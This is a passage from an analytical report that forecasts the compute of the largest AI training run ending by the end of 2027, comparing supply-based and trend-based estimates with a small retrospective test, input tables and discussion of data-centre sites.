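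But the August 2024 result, including whether averaging helped, depends on which model the trend starts from. Epoch AI's trend calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, which was smaller than Gemini Ultra and came out later. That trend would have been 3.4 times too low for Grok 4 and 2.3 times too low for Astra. The supply forecast was too high, so the errors would have partly cancelled, and the average would have been only about 1.9 times too high in both cases.

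Nearly all of the error in the supply column comes from the shares. Epoch AI's inputs imply that one run uses 16% of the world's chips, and Dean's imply 3.6%, whereas Astra used about 1%. A forecaster in April 2025 could instead have taken the share from Grok 3, whose 100,000 H100s were 1.2% of Dean's estimate for the stock at the end of 2024. The same share of Dean's 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 is 212,000. Astra used about 250,000, so this forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.2. It is the most accurate of the forecasts, but it benefits from hindsight, since nobody in April 2025 had a reason to expect the combined share to stay level.

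Four rows with two outcomes are weak evidence about which method is better. If the two methods were equally good and their results independent, one or the other would win both times in half of all such tests. The outcomes are also uncertain, since an undisclosed run of 4e27 FLOP at Google or Anthropic in 2026 would make the April 2025 trend forecast almost right and the August 2024 one too low. The test does show that supply forecasts failed at the step from chips to training runs, because the error there was more than tenfold in one case, while the chip forecasts were much closer.

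### A range for the end of 2027

The forecast below is for the largest run that ends by 31 December 2027. That run's chips have to be working by about the middle of that year. The table gives a low, middle and high value for every term.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running in mid-2027 | 50 million H100e | 63 million | 80 million | 50 million sold by the end of 2026, 2.6-fold growth; delay of two quarters, one or none |
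| Lab share | 11% | 15% | 20% | OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, growing 1.0-, 1.2- or 1.5-fold a year |
| Run share | 6% | 12% | 25% | Half of Astra's, Astra's, and the lower part of GPT-4.5's range |
| Peak speed per H100e | 1e15 FLOP per second | 2e15 | 2e15 | 16-bit or 8-bit numbers |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% | Inside the 20 to 60% that Epoch AI's 2025 projection assumed |
| Run time | 90 days | 130 days | 180 days | Slow growth from about 100 days |

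With the middle value for every input, the largest run uses 1.1 million H100e and reaches 1.0e28 FLOP. The low values together give 8e26 FLOP, which is probably less than OpenAI has already used for Astra, and the high values together give 6e28. The inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. If their errors are independent, the range is about 3e27 to 2.5e28 FLOP.

The trend forecast starts from Astra and has its own inputs:

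| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's training compute | 8.6e26 FLOP (16-bit, 100 days) | 1.7e27 (8-bit, 100 days) | 2.6e27 (8-bit, 150 days) |
| Growth per year, for 1.3 years | 4-fold | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| Largest run at the end of 2027 | 5e27 FLOP | 1.4e28 | 2.8e28 |

If the developer can use at most half of its chips for the run, the ceiling in the middle case is 4e28 FLOP, which half of its 9.5 million H100e would perform in 130 days. Neither forecast reaches that. Averaging the logarithms of the two forecasts with equal weight gives 1.2e28 FLOP, about seven times Astra, with a range from 4e27 to 2.7e28. The range averages the end points of the two forecasts' ranges and is hardly narrower than either, because both forecasts depend on the same guesses about Astra and would err together. It has perhaps an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but that figure is a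 judgment because the retrospective test is too small to calibrate the range.

The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects similar figures, with the largest models going from 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026 to 2e28 in 2028. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger run, in which a 10-gigawatt network of 3.7 million GB200s performs 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days. The network amounts to roughly 9 million H100e, nearly the developer's entire fleet in the middle case.

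Sites large enough for a mid-sized run already exist. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100e, and Google's Goodnight site should have 2 million by October 2027, according to Epoch AI. The high case needs 4 million H100e by summer 2027. No single site on Epoch AI's list will be that large even by January 2028, so the developer would have to split the run across sites.
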